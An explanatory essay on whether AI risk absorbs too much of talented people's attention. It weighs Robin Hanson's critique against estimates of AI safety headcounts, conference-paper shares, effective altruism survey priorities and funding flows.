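# The share of talented researchers' attention devoted to AI risk, and whether it is excessive

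## What the claim says, and what the share is a share of

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The usual worries are that very capable systems pursue goals nobody meant to give them and resist correction, or that a small group uses obedient systems to seize power permanently. Before 2010, a few writers argued about this online. The subject now has a large following, and some people work on it for a living. Some critics now say it occupies too many of the able people who think seriously about the future or want to do good through their careers, while others answer that almost nobody works on it.

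Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put the critics' case most clearly in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. Asked how many people should work on AI risk, he said the number should never be zero, because somebody has to know enough to judge when the time for serious work has come. He said a dozen could be fine, and he would accept a hundred if their research also advanced neighbouring subjects such as decision theory. He was less worried about the number of academics than about "the percentage of altruistic mind space it takes", by which he seems to have meant the attention of people who think about the future and want to improve it. He said that tens or hundreds of thousands of people think about the future on the side, and that far too many of them focus on AI risk, about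 which they can do very little.

The software developer Maciej Cegłowski had made a harsher version of the charge three years earlier, in his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He argued that believers multiply astronomical numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities, and so conclude that no other problem is rational to work on. He thought the underlying arguments were bad, and if they are, nearly any attention to them is too much. Hanson, by contrast, told AI Impacts that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and will then deserve a fair bit of effort. Someone who believes that AI may one day be catastrophic can therefore still agree with Hanson that too many futurists spend their time on it today.

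### The field, the movement and the careers organisation

AI safety is work meant to reduce AI risk. It includes technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), interpretability (working out how a model's internal processes produce its behaviour) and evaluation (testing what a model can and will do). It also includes AI governance, which deals with the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. The field employs managers, fundraisers and writers too, and a count that includes them is much larger.

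Many of its people come from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. They call a problem area a cause; familiar causes include global health, farm animal welfare, pandemics and AI risk. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) lists impartiality, prioritisation and scope sensitivity among the movement's principles. Scope sensitivity means giving a problem more weight the more individuals it affects. People who hold these principles expect to concentrate on a few causes, so they do not see an uneven distribution of effort as a problem in itself.

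80,000 Hours is an EA careers organisation, though its audience is now much wider. It offers free articles, a podcast, a job board and individual advice. In its strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) says it wants to reach students and professionals, mostly aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability" and open to impartial, altruistic reasoning. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 it turned its proactive effort towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work).

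80,000 Hours is also the clearest source for the opposite claim. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says that far too few people work on AI risks, and estimates that about 1,000 research the alignment and control of AI. The organisation's strategy document gives a larger figure, a few thousand, because it counts everyone working to make advanced AI go well. Both figures are small compared with the millions who, by the organisation's estimate, work on conventional social issues.

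These two claims can both be true, since a thousand researchers can be too few for the world even if AI risk fills too much of the conversation among futurists. They conflict when applied to talented, altruistic young adults who have not yet chosen a career. Long saw this during the interview and suggested to Hanson that "mind space" could be measured by what 80,000 Hours tells such people to do. Hanson liked the idea. He would advise them to study many scenarios other than AI risk and report what they find, because the world needs more futurists.

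By Long's measure, the share has grown since 2019. When 80,000 Hours announced its new direction, it said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, and conceded that other causes would be more neglected as a result. The measure has limits, since some people ignore advice and the organisation still says that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

### The choice of base

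Hanson recognized that his complaint depends on which population the share is measured against. Serious researchers on AI risk are a tiny fraction of the world's population, but the people who think and talk about AI risk are, in his words, "this huge thing" compared with everyone willing to think seriously about the future. The first comparison counts only researchers, while the second counts anyone who takes the subject seriously, so the numerator changes along with the base. He gave no percentage and cited no survey, so the claim rests on his impression after following the discussion for more than a decade.

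Five bases recur in the dispute.

- All AI researchers. This base shows how much of the technical field works on making AI safe as against making it more capable. The answer shifts with the definition, because everyone who publishes on machine learning is a far larger group than the people who build the most advanced systems.
- The staff of AI companies. The columnist Parmy Olson uses it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Hers is a rough estimate, and her concerns include ordinary errors and harm to users' mental health, so "safety" here reaches beyond catastrophic risk.
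- Effective altruists. One can count members, jobs or donations, and the movement has no firm boundary. This is the base on which a high share is easiest to find, since the movement set out to pick a few priorities.
- People who think seriously about the future. This is Hanson's own base. It takes in professional forecasters, academics, writers and hobbyists, and nobody keeps a register of them.
- People already worried about AI risk. Hanson turned to this base when Bergal described the researcher Paul Christiano's plan to use AI systems to check slightly smarter ones. He had no objection to Christiano pursuing the plan, given the assumption that human-level AI might come soon from present techniques. He asked how much of the attention of worried people such work should absorb. On this base the dispute is about the division of labour inside the field.

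80,000 Hours prefers to compare the number of people working on AI risk with the number working on another problem, such as climate change or global health, to see which problem has too few people for its size. This comparison uses none of the denominators above.

Another difficulty with Hanson's base is that AI risk can enlarge it. In an invented case, 1,000 people think seriously about the future, 300 of them mainly about AI. News about AI then draws in 1,000 newcomers who think only about AI. The share rises from 30 to 65 percent, although the other 700 people still study other scenarios. The percentage alone therefore cannot show whether AI risk has pulled people away from other subjects or, as may equally be the case, recruited people who would otherwise not have thought about the future.

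### Attention, research and ability

Attention, in this dispute, covers reading, talking, arguing online and worrying. Research is sustained work, usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the amount one full-time person does. Hanson distinguished the two when he contrasted "the 100 experts" with "the 100,000 fans" and said that the experts would find it easier to speak with proper caution if the fans were not there. His numbers were illustrative, but if each expert worked forty hours a week and each fan gave the subject one hour, the fans would spend 100,000 hours a week on it, twenty-five times the experts' 4,000. A measure of attention would therefore consist almost entirely of fans' time, which a measure of research would exclude.

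A fan's spare time is also a different resource from a researcher's working time. An accountant who reads about AI risk on the train has not left biology to do it, and would not take up pandemic research if the topic disappeared. Hanson replies that such people could still think and talk about something more useful. That is true, but the loss is smaller than when a trained scientist's attention is diverted. The charge of excessive attention is most serious when attention leads to a career, which is why Long's proposal about careers advice was a good one.

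The remedies differ too. Hanson pointed out that funders mostly ask how many research posts to pay for, whereas the question for mind space is how many scenarios people should have in view. Abolishing posts would not change how much attention the fans give to AI risk. He suggested a book with twenty chapters on the future, one of them on AI risk, followed by the talks and recommendations that a successful book brings.

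80,000 Hours sees the same gap between talk and work but draws the opposite lesson. It says that it can feel as if everyone is talking about AI, yet surprisingly few people work on the gravest risks. It finds only tens of people working directly on the danger that somebody uses AI to concentrate power. The talk has certainly not shrunk since Hanson complained about it. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) described the conversation as "much larger" than in its early days and added that its participants no longer engaged with him.

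It is hard to say how widely people in the field share his view about mind space. Bergal told him in the interview that many of the people she had talked to agreed that AI risk took up too much of it. AI Impacts later added a correction to the transcript, saying that the remark was wrong about the people the group had interviewed and was based on Bergal's private conversations. The remark is therefore weak evidence that some people in the field hold this view.

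Differences in ability further complicate the counting. A headcount gives everyone equal weight, but the complaint is usually about the most talented people, and 80,000 Hours chooses its audience on the assumption that career impact is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of the total. Suppose that in a group of 1,000, a hundred people can each achieve ten times as much as each of the other 900, and that 50 of the hundred and 45 of the rest go into AI safety. AI safety then has 9.5 percent of the group by headcount, but about 29 percent when people are weighted by what they can achieve. A critic who says that AI risk absorbs the best minds and a defender who says that it employs hardly anyone could both be describing this group correctly.

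The weights in a weighted count are hard to set, because impact shows only late in a career, if at all, and early signs such as degrees, prizes and places on selective programmes partly reflect what fashionable fields reward. Talent for one kind of work may also be of little use in another. A gifted machine-learning engineer who left AI safety would not automatically become a gifted epidemiologist, so pandemic research loses less from her choice to work on AI safety than her general ability suggests.

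### Why a share needs a benchmark

No percentage is excessive in itself. Even nine in ten of a hospital's surgeons may be too few on the night of a train crash. A critic who calls a share of attention too high has to say what the share should be and why, and people in this dispute use at least three different standards to decide that.

One standard for judging whether the share is excessive is probability. Hanson holds that effort should be roughly proportional to how likely a scenario is, with some adjustment for extreme consequences. Another is marginal value, the good that one more person would do given the work already under way. 80,000 Hours uses this standard when it rates problems by importance, tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how little work a problem receives for its size). The present share matters here only indirectly, because the next recruit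 to a crowded field is likely to add less than the last one did. The third standard is timing, since a share that is right in one decade may be wasteful in an earlier one, when nobody yet knows what the systems will look like.

Two people can accept the same count of researchers on the same base and still disagree about whether it is too high, because they apply different standards. An unlikely catastrophe may deserve the next ten recruits if nobody is working on it and they could accomplish a lot, while a likely one may deserve none for now if no useful work can be done until later.

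Hanson argues from both probability and timing, and much of his argument depends on when he expects human-level AI to arrive. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, noted that he put it a century or several centuries away, compared with the roughly fifty years that AI researchers gave, and thought this gap explained much of his disagreement with people in the field. If that is right, his complaint is much less persuasive to anyone who, like 80,000 Hours now, finds it plausible that companies will build AGI within a decade.

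Hanson has since offered a reason that depends less on dates. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most of the issues people have with AI, such as falling wages and descendants who no longer share our values, are issues with the future in general, which AI may only bring on sooner. If so, there is less point in thinking about AI in particular. This inference is open to doubt, because changes that would otherwise take centuries are much harder to adapt to if they arrive within a few years, which would make the acceleration itself a reason to study AI.

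## How many people work on AI safety, compared with AI as a whole

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so their number can only be estimated. Researchers and journalists have counted the staff of safety organisations, searched public profiles for safety staff at the largest AI companies, and sorted tens of thousands of conference papers by subject. Estimates of AI safety's share of AI range from about one in 800 to about one in eight, depending on the method and the total used for comparison. Most of that range comes from differences in what is counted.

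### A list of organisations

The most detailed headcount is by Stephen McAleese, who published an estimate in 2022 and a new one in September 2025. He listed the organisations that worked on AI safety, estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each and added them up. His 2022 estimate left out short-term problems such as the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI. It came to about 300 people in technical research and 100 in governance and other non-technical work, 400 in total. His 2025 estimate was 620 FTEs at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones, about 1,100 in total. Another version of the 2025 count uses slightly different lists and has 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, nearly the same total.

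For the 2025 count, McAleese found organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he admitted was an intuitive guess for each organisation. Some of the larger entries are public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, to which he gave 75 full-time equivalents across the two lists, and the European AI Office, to which he gave 50. More than half of the technical entries have five people or fewer, so a bad guess about any one of them would affect the total much less than leaving out a whole category of researcher.

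A reader who does technical safety research at a university objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. The reader said that many academics work on safety, some of them full time, without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and American centres for "responsible AI". McAleese agreed that he had used the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He said his count would miss, for example, someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

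McAleese also overcounted in places. He counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, but one of its staff told him that perhaps a quarter of its work bore on the governance of very powerful AI. Cutting that entry by three quarters would lower his total of 1,100 by only about 19. He probably missed more people than he overcounted, and the academic thought so too.

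Another reader estimated how large the omissions are. In 2022 McAleese put the technical field of 2016 at fewer than 50 people, but in 2025 he revised the 2016 number to more than 100. The reader inferred that people can work on safety for years before being counted, so the present figure might need raising by 50 to 100 percent. Some of the revision, however, comes from a change in method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, while in 2025 he used each one's current headcount for every year of its existence. Google DeepMind therefore appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This inflates the past figures and is no evidence that the present one is too low. But McAleese had also found more organisations, which gives the reader's argument some support.

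### How fast the headcount has grown

The same shortcut affects the growth rate. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his yearly totals and got growth of 21 percent a year in technical FTEs and 24 percent in technical organisations. At 21 percent, the number of people doubles in a little over three and a half years. But if the early totals are too high, the true rate is probably higher.

Comparing his two published headcounts avoids the problem, but he didn't compile them in the same way. Between 2022 and 2025, the technical headcount rose from 300 to 620, or 27 percent a year, and the total rose from 400 to 1,100, or about 40 percent a year. The 2025 list is longer partly because he searched harder. The 2022 figure also included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, and he made no general allowance for such people in 2025. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of 20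 to 40 percent growth a year.

The Transformer article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives a similar picture. It reports that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risk in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and six times as many by 2025, which is growth of 29 percent a year. The 2025 figure matches McAleese's and may well come from him, so it is not much of an independent check. The 2018 figure is also uncertain, since one estimate from 2020 put the technical field at only about 50 people.

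Another of McAleese's readers pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 a few years later, and thought that research into making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If that is right, the safety organisations have doubled in size without growing relative to the companies developing AI.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

McAleese's method works worst for the AI companies, which publish research but no figures for safety staff. The companies declined to give Olson such figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. According to her column, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. They made up a little under 3.4 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

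Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public material for evidence of safety-related work. It defined such work broadly, including aligning models with human values, keeping systems secure and preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting faults. Bounty participants are often outsiders, and if some of the 373 are not employees, the true share of employees who work on safety is smaller.

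The companies that replied thought the number far too low, but none supplied a better one. OpenAI said that it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said that an extensive team worked on safety across the company. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams. xAI did not reply.

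Anthropic's point is fair. An engineer might spend two days a week teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and the other three making it better at writing code. Glass.ai couldn't learn from her title or LinkedIn profile that two-fifths of her job is safety work. Still, it is reasonable to distrust a company that disputes a count without publishing its own, particularly when it benefits from looking careful.

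The 11,000 also include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of them had technical jobs, including all 373 safety staff, nearly 7 percent of technical staff would work on safety. Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportion.

The two estimates for Anthropic best illustrate how much the definition matters. McAleese counted 40 technical FTEs there, a third of Glass.ai's 119. The estimates are six months apart, but at the growth rates above, 40 would have grown only to about 45 in that time. McAleese looked for teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from what they published. He also left Anthropic out of his non-technical list, although he included ten governance staff each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Across both lists, he counted 105 safety FTEs at the three companies. Replacing his figures for them with Glass.ai's,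 and adding xAI, would raise his worldwide total by about a quarter.

### Conference papers

Counting papers avoids the need to rely on job titles. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at a few large annual conferences, and anyone can read the abstracts. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven cover machine learning and language technology, and three cover ethics and society. Silva mainly wanted to find out how AI research treats harm to Black people, and measured the growth of safety research as one step in that.

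The ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Much of the rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the share went from 1.5 to 4 percent. In 2025 safety overtook research on AI ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and other harms to people and groups. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout, although their number nearly quadrupled as the conferences grew.

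Silva based the definition of safety on the policies of the leading AI companies and the field's own research agendas. A safety paper is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and other catastrophic risks. Silva put general work on making models reliable in a separate class. The definition is broad in one respect, because it includes research that yields general insight into how models work, even from toy models. Interpretability makes up 35 percent of the safety papers, and a researcher can write an interpretability paper purely out of curiosity about neural networks. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from the whole period deal mainly with dangerous-capability tests, scheming and deception by models, biological risk, or control, which means limiting what an untrustworthy model can do.

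Silva used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese language model with freely downloadable weights, to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning based on its title and abstract. Silva instructed the model to keep unclear cases as safety or ethics, and it identified 3,172 candidate safety papers. A later version of the model rechecked these with much longer instructions and removed those in which safety was only a side note, leaving 2,182.

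To check the labels, Silva ran a second model, Google's Gemma 4, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89. They agreed less often on whether a candidate should be kept on the second reading, at 85 percent with a kappa of 0.46. One of the study's authors then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed. The reviewer sided with the DeepSeek model in 29 of 34 cases from the second reading, but in only 12 of 30 from the initial sorting. The other 18 were papers that DeepSeek should have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so any errors they shared would have gone unnoticed.

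The weak point is therefore the line between safety papers and papers that merely mention safety, which makes the growth figure much less certain than the 2025 share. Silva reports that the share of candidates was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the share of confirmed papers in every year. Counting all the candidates would put safety at 2 to 2.5 percent in 2020 and around 8 percent in 2025. The share would still have risen steeply, but by a factor of three or four instead of the thirteen found by counting only confirmed papers.

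The definition of safety can also change the level. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had earlier classified papers from many of the same conferences, counted robustness and software verification as safety. Silva could match 1,882 of the papers they called safety, but Silva's first sorting put only 27 percent of these in that class and most of the rest in reliability or general machine learning.

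*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a still higher share, using a broader definition of safety and a narrower set of papers. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five large AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, the study classed 1,178 of them, or 12.5 percent, as research on safety and reliability. That included work on bias and on faults in products already on sale, much of which Silva would have put under ethics or reliability. The institutions are also unusual, since they include Anthropic and OpenAI, and the study treated everything those two published as research on generative AI.

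A newer count of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, suggests that the share has kept rising. Safety made up 6.1 percent of papers in 2025 and 8.3 percent (999 of 11,979) in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML. The count used another DeepSeek model and almost the same classes as Silva, so the two studies probably share some mistakes.

They also looked for the institutions behind each safety paper, which bears on the objection to McAleese's list. They found a known safety organisation, training programme or funder behind five of the nine safety papers in 2019, and behind 150 (16 percent) of the 954 in 2026 whose full text they could get. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much. Most safety papers now come from people with no visible connection to the organisations that McAleese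 counted.

That would explain why safety papers multiplied almost fortyfold in five years while the staff of safety organisations only doubled in three. The growth in papers doesn't imply that McAleese overlooked thousands of full-time researchers. If an average safety paper has six authors who each spend a month on it, it represents half an FTE, and the 1,282 papers of 2025 come to about 640 FTEs, some of whom are already in his lists. The number of authors and the time each spends are invented, but they suggest that the papers are compatible with a technical field up to twice the size of his 620, spread over a much larger number of people who each do a little.

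### The shares side by side

A careful estimate by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, put the number of people in AI development jobs in the United States at about 519,000 in March 2026, less than 1 percent of American employment. CSET counted jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. This excludes people who only use AI tools in other work, whom earlier counts often included. CSET trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs in advertisements, then used a large set of employee profiles to estimate how many people hold them.

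| Count and base | Share | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 620 technical FTEs, against 519,000 American AI developers (CSET) | 0.12% | Specialists at safety organisations are very few beside the AI workforce | The true share: the FTEs are worldwide, the base is American, and many academics are missing |
| Glass.ai's 373 safety staff, against more than 11,000 employees of four companies (Olson) | under 3.4% | The rough size of the visible safety staff where companies build leading models | Safety work by people with other titles, or the share of technical staff |
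| 1,282 safety papers, against 20,160 accepted at ten conferences in 2025 (Silva) | 6.4% | The place of safety in published research, and its direction | Hours worked, unpublished research, or the authors' reasons |
| 1,178 safety and reliability papers, against 9,439 on generative AI (Strauss and colleagues) | 12.5% | The weight of safety, broadly understood, at leading institutions | Work on catastrophic risk alone, or AI research in general |

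Adding McAleese's non-technical staff to the top row would raise the share to 0.21 percent, though policy analysts are not really part of a workforce of developers. Correcting the row's obvious defects would not make the share large. If McAleese had found only one in ten technical safety researchers, the full number would be 6,200, still equal to only 1.2 percent of the American developers. Counting developers worldwide would make the percentage smaller.

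Most of the half million do nothing that bears on catastrophic risk, which is a better reason to doubt that row. CSET's count includes developers who adapt existing models for tasks such as sorting a bank's letters, and no one would propose adding a safety researcher for each of them. McAleese made the same point in 2022 about a claim that more than 100,000 people were working on AI capabilities. He would have counted only those who advance the state of the art, which would have given a far lower figure. The companies' staff are the more relevant comparison for judging whether safety research can keep up with the most advanced systems, even though the estimate of their number is poor.

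AI safety is a minority interest within AI on all these measures, which supports 80,000 Hours' view that few people work on it. The measures have little bearing on Hanson's complaint, because hardly any of CSET's developers are futurists, professional or amateur.

### The trainees of 2026

McAleese's second count is more than a year old, and many people have trained for the field since then. Most of them have come through fellowships, short programmes in which newcomers do a project, usually research, under an experienced mentor. An April 2026 survey of hiring in AI safety projected that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish such programmes that year, about twice the number of people McAleese counted in the entire field.

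The two numbers measure different things, however. A fellow who spends three months on a project contributes a quarter of an FTE that year, so if three months is typical, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows amount to 500 to 625 FTEs. Some people also go through more than one programme, so the number of people who trained in 2026 is somewhat lower than the number of places they filled. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine advanced fellowships, found that 21.5 percent had done at least one other programme.

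It is harder to predict how many will stay. The same analysis suggests, as a preliminary result, that around 80 percent of alumni still work in AI safety. That figure comes from later-stage programmes, whose fellows have often worked on safety already, so it is not a reliable estimate for everyone who completes a first project. If 2,000 new people finished in 2026 and 80 percent of them stayed, the field would gain 1,600 people in a single year and more than double, which seems unlikely.

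The organisations would also struggle to employ them. At the end of 2025, MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said that even where they had the money to pay junior researchers, they had too few senior ones to supervise them, so they mainly hired people who could work with little guidance. Presumably, some fellows who don't get these jobs will do safety research at a university, where McAleese would probably not count them, and others will give up safety research.

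Fellowship acceptance rates give some idea of how many people would like to join the field. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. If all of them were that selective, 2,000 places would imply nearly 70,000 applications. The number of applicants must be far smaller, because some programmes are easier to enter and keen candidates apply to several, but it is probably still much larger than the number of people with jobs in the field. These applicants are closer to the people Hanson had in mind than anyone in the table, since they already want to work on AI risk but most do not yet do so.

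No equally detailed headcount has replaced McAleese's. If his total of 1,100 has grown by 20 to 40 percent a year, it would be roughly 1,300 to 1,550 by September 2026, not including the academics he left out. The April survey lists a reliable figure for 2026, covering managers and advocates as well as researchers, among the things the field should know about itself but doesn't.

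## How much of effective altruism's talent goes to AI

AI safety is a small part of AI research but one of the largest causes in effective altruism. Its share of the movement depends on whether one counts members' stated priorities, donations or members' jobs. Reasonable figures exist for priorities and donations but hardly any for jobs, which matter most to the complaint that AI risk takes too much talent.

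### What members think should come first

The main evidence on opinion is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) reported how about 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". AI risks tied for first with global health and poverty. About 35 percent of respondents rated AI a top priority and 30 percent gave global health that rating, while about 70 percent put each in one of the two highest categories.

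People could give several causes the top rating, so these percentages are not shares of the membership. Animal welfare got the top rating from 21 percent and biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological attacks) from 15 percent, which brings the total above 100. In 2015 global health was far ahead, but AI's average rating has risen steadily since the survey first included it.

Pedersen and Moss also asked respondents to divide the movement's resources among a few broad categories. On average, people gave about 35 percent to longtermist causes, meaning those that matter mainly for the long-run future. Causes that help people in the near term got slightly more, and animals got about 24 percent. The longtermist category also included global catastrophic risks such as pandemics, so AI's share was roughly 35 percent at most. Probably few respondents counted AI as a near-term cause,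 even if they expected an AI disaster within ten years, since people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category.

A much smaller survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, separates AI from the other risks. In it, 25 people at a meeting of the movement's leaders said what share of the movement's resources each cause should get over the next five years. On average, they gave 45.2 percent to longtermist causes, including 26.8 percent to AI. If ordinary members divided their longtermist share in the same proportion, they would give AI about 21 percent.

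The leaders disagreed widely around this average, with individual answers for AI ranging from about 5 to 45 percent. The organisers chose whom to invite with branding and funding decisions in mind, and respondents had half an hour for the whole questionnaire. Still, leaders in a similar survey in 2019 gave AI about the same share. Despite the progress in AI between the two surveys, the main change was that leaders in 2024 wanted more for global health and farm animals.

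Nobody can check whether EA Survey respondents are typical of the movement, because it has no firm boundary. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged members, who are also less keen on AI risk work, respond less often. In the 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents gave longtermist causes 38.9 percent of resources, and the others gave 29.7 percent. The overall averages imply that about 55 percent of respondents called themselves highly engaged. If only a quarter of the movement were highly engaged, the longtermist share would fall from about 35 to 32 percent, so this bias is fairly small.

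Correcting for people who have stopped answering is harder. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, about 40 percent fewer than in 2022, and some of the missing people may have left because they no longer shared the movement's priorities. Another survey of the movement, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, concluded that its respondents were lukewarm about longtermism, based partly on their answers about whether longtermist causes should be the main focus.

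### Where the money goes

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) estimates that more than 70 organisations that raise or direct donations to effective charities moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The estimate is based on figures collected by Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to such charities. Half of the money came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Another quarter came from GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives in poor countries.

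| Source of the money in 2025 | Total | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| GiveWell | about $490 million | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All others | about $490 million | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Whole movement | about $2 billion | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Moore made these rough splits with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The rest went to climate change and work that was hard to classify.

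The column for catastrophic risks includes pandemics, so AI's share has to be estimated from other sources. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million. That alone is between a sixth and a fifth of Moore's total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's donors, lists about $150 million from other donors, which would bring the share to a quarter. The true share is probably in between, because Moore's total leaves out some of those donors and the bulletin may count some grants twice. AI therefore received about the share of 2025 funding that members and leaders had said it should.

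AI's share was much smaller a few years earlier. Todd (2021), in *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, estimated that AI received 10 percent of the movement's funding in 2019 and global health received 44 percent.

AI's share of the movement's donations will almost certainly be larger in 2026. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, compared with $168 million in 2024. Adding the bulletin's forecasts for other donors, except the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, which are not really part of the movement, gives about $1.5 billion. Even if donations to everything else doubled, AI would receive around a third of the total. This projection is rough, and its second-largest forecast, for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, just doubles a mid-year figure.

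Global health is also getting much more money. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had promised GiveWell $1 billion. GiveWell expects its 2026 grants to approach or exceed that amount, which would be more than double its 2025 total. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving has said the increase could be a one-off. AI's share of the money can therefore rise even while funding for other causes grows.

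Year-to-year comparisons have misled people before, partly because funders often publish grants months late. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco (2025) at first concluded that the movement's grants had fallen steadily since 2022 and that AI was taking funding from global health. Jacco had estimated GiveWell's total for 2025 by doubling its grants up to June. Jacco withdrew some of the conclusions after readers supplied missing figures and one found that the largest funder's database might lack half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. A quick breakdown of the largest funder's grants suggested that AI's growth had not come at the expense of other catastrophic risks, whose funding stayed about level over roughly five years.

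### What members work on

Donations probably understate AI's share of effective altruism's talent. GiveWell has 79 people on its research team and Coefficient Giving has about 70 working on AI safety, and each group expects to direct around $1 billion this year. But much of GiveWell's money pays for bed nets, vaccination and malaria medicine, which health workers outside the movement deliver. Much of the AI money pays researchers, and Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to raise salaries so that they can compete for top talent. A million dollars for AI safety therefore probably employs more effective altruists than a million for global health.

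Todd's estimates for 2019 show a similar pattern. AI received only a tenth of the funding, but it was one of the areas that the movement's workers favoured most, along with animal welfare and work on the movement itself. In the version 80,000 Hours published, he asked readers to treat the figures as extremely rough. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate since.

The 2024 EA Survey's career results do not show what share of effective altruists work on AI, because they sort people by the kind of work they do, such as research or earning money to give away, and not by cause. About 29 percent of respondents, or roughly 600 people across all causes, said that their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important problem. McAleese counted 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety alone, so dividing that count by the survey's would put AI's share above 100 percent. Either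 many people in AI safety are not effective altruists or the survey misses many who are, and probably both are true.

Members' opinions about AI are also an unreliable guide to how many of them work on it. In a discussion of *Effective altruism will be great again* (2026), an essay by Matt Reardon, a former careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, one commenter said that many members who work on other causes agree that AI is the most important issue of the time. These members, the commenter said, have doctorates, contacts and jobs in other fields, often because they followed the movement's advice ten years ago, and they do not plan to start again. If there are many such people, the share of members who work on AI is smaller than the share who consider it the most important issue, at least among those in mid-career.

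Another commenter looked at the job board of Probably Good, a careers organisation that covers many causes. It had posted 148 roles in four days, and only 10 of them (7 percent) carried the AI safety label, though a few others involved AI. That share is far below any of the others, but a low figure is to be expected there, because people who want to work on AI can use 80,000 Hours, which has raised its standard for listing other jobs. A better count would combine the boards, remove duplicates and cover several months. Even that would measure only where organisations want new staff, and a fast-growing field advertises more jobs for its size than a stable one.

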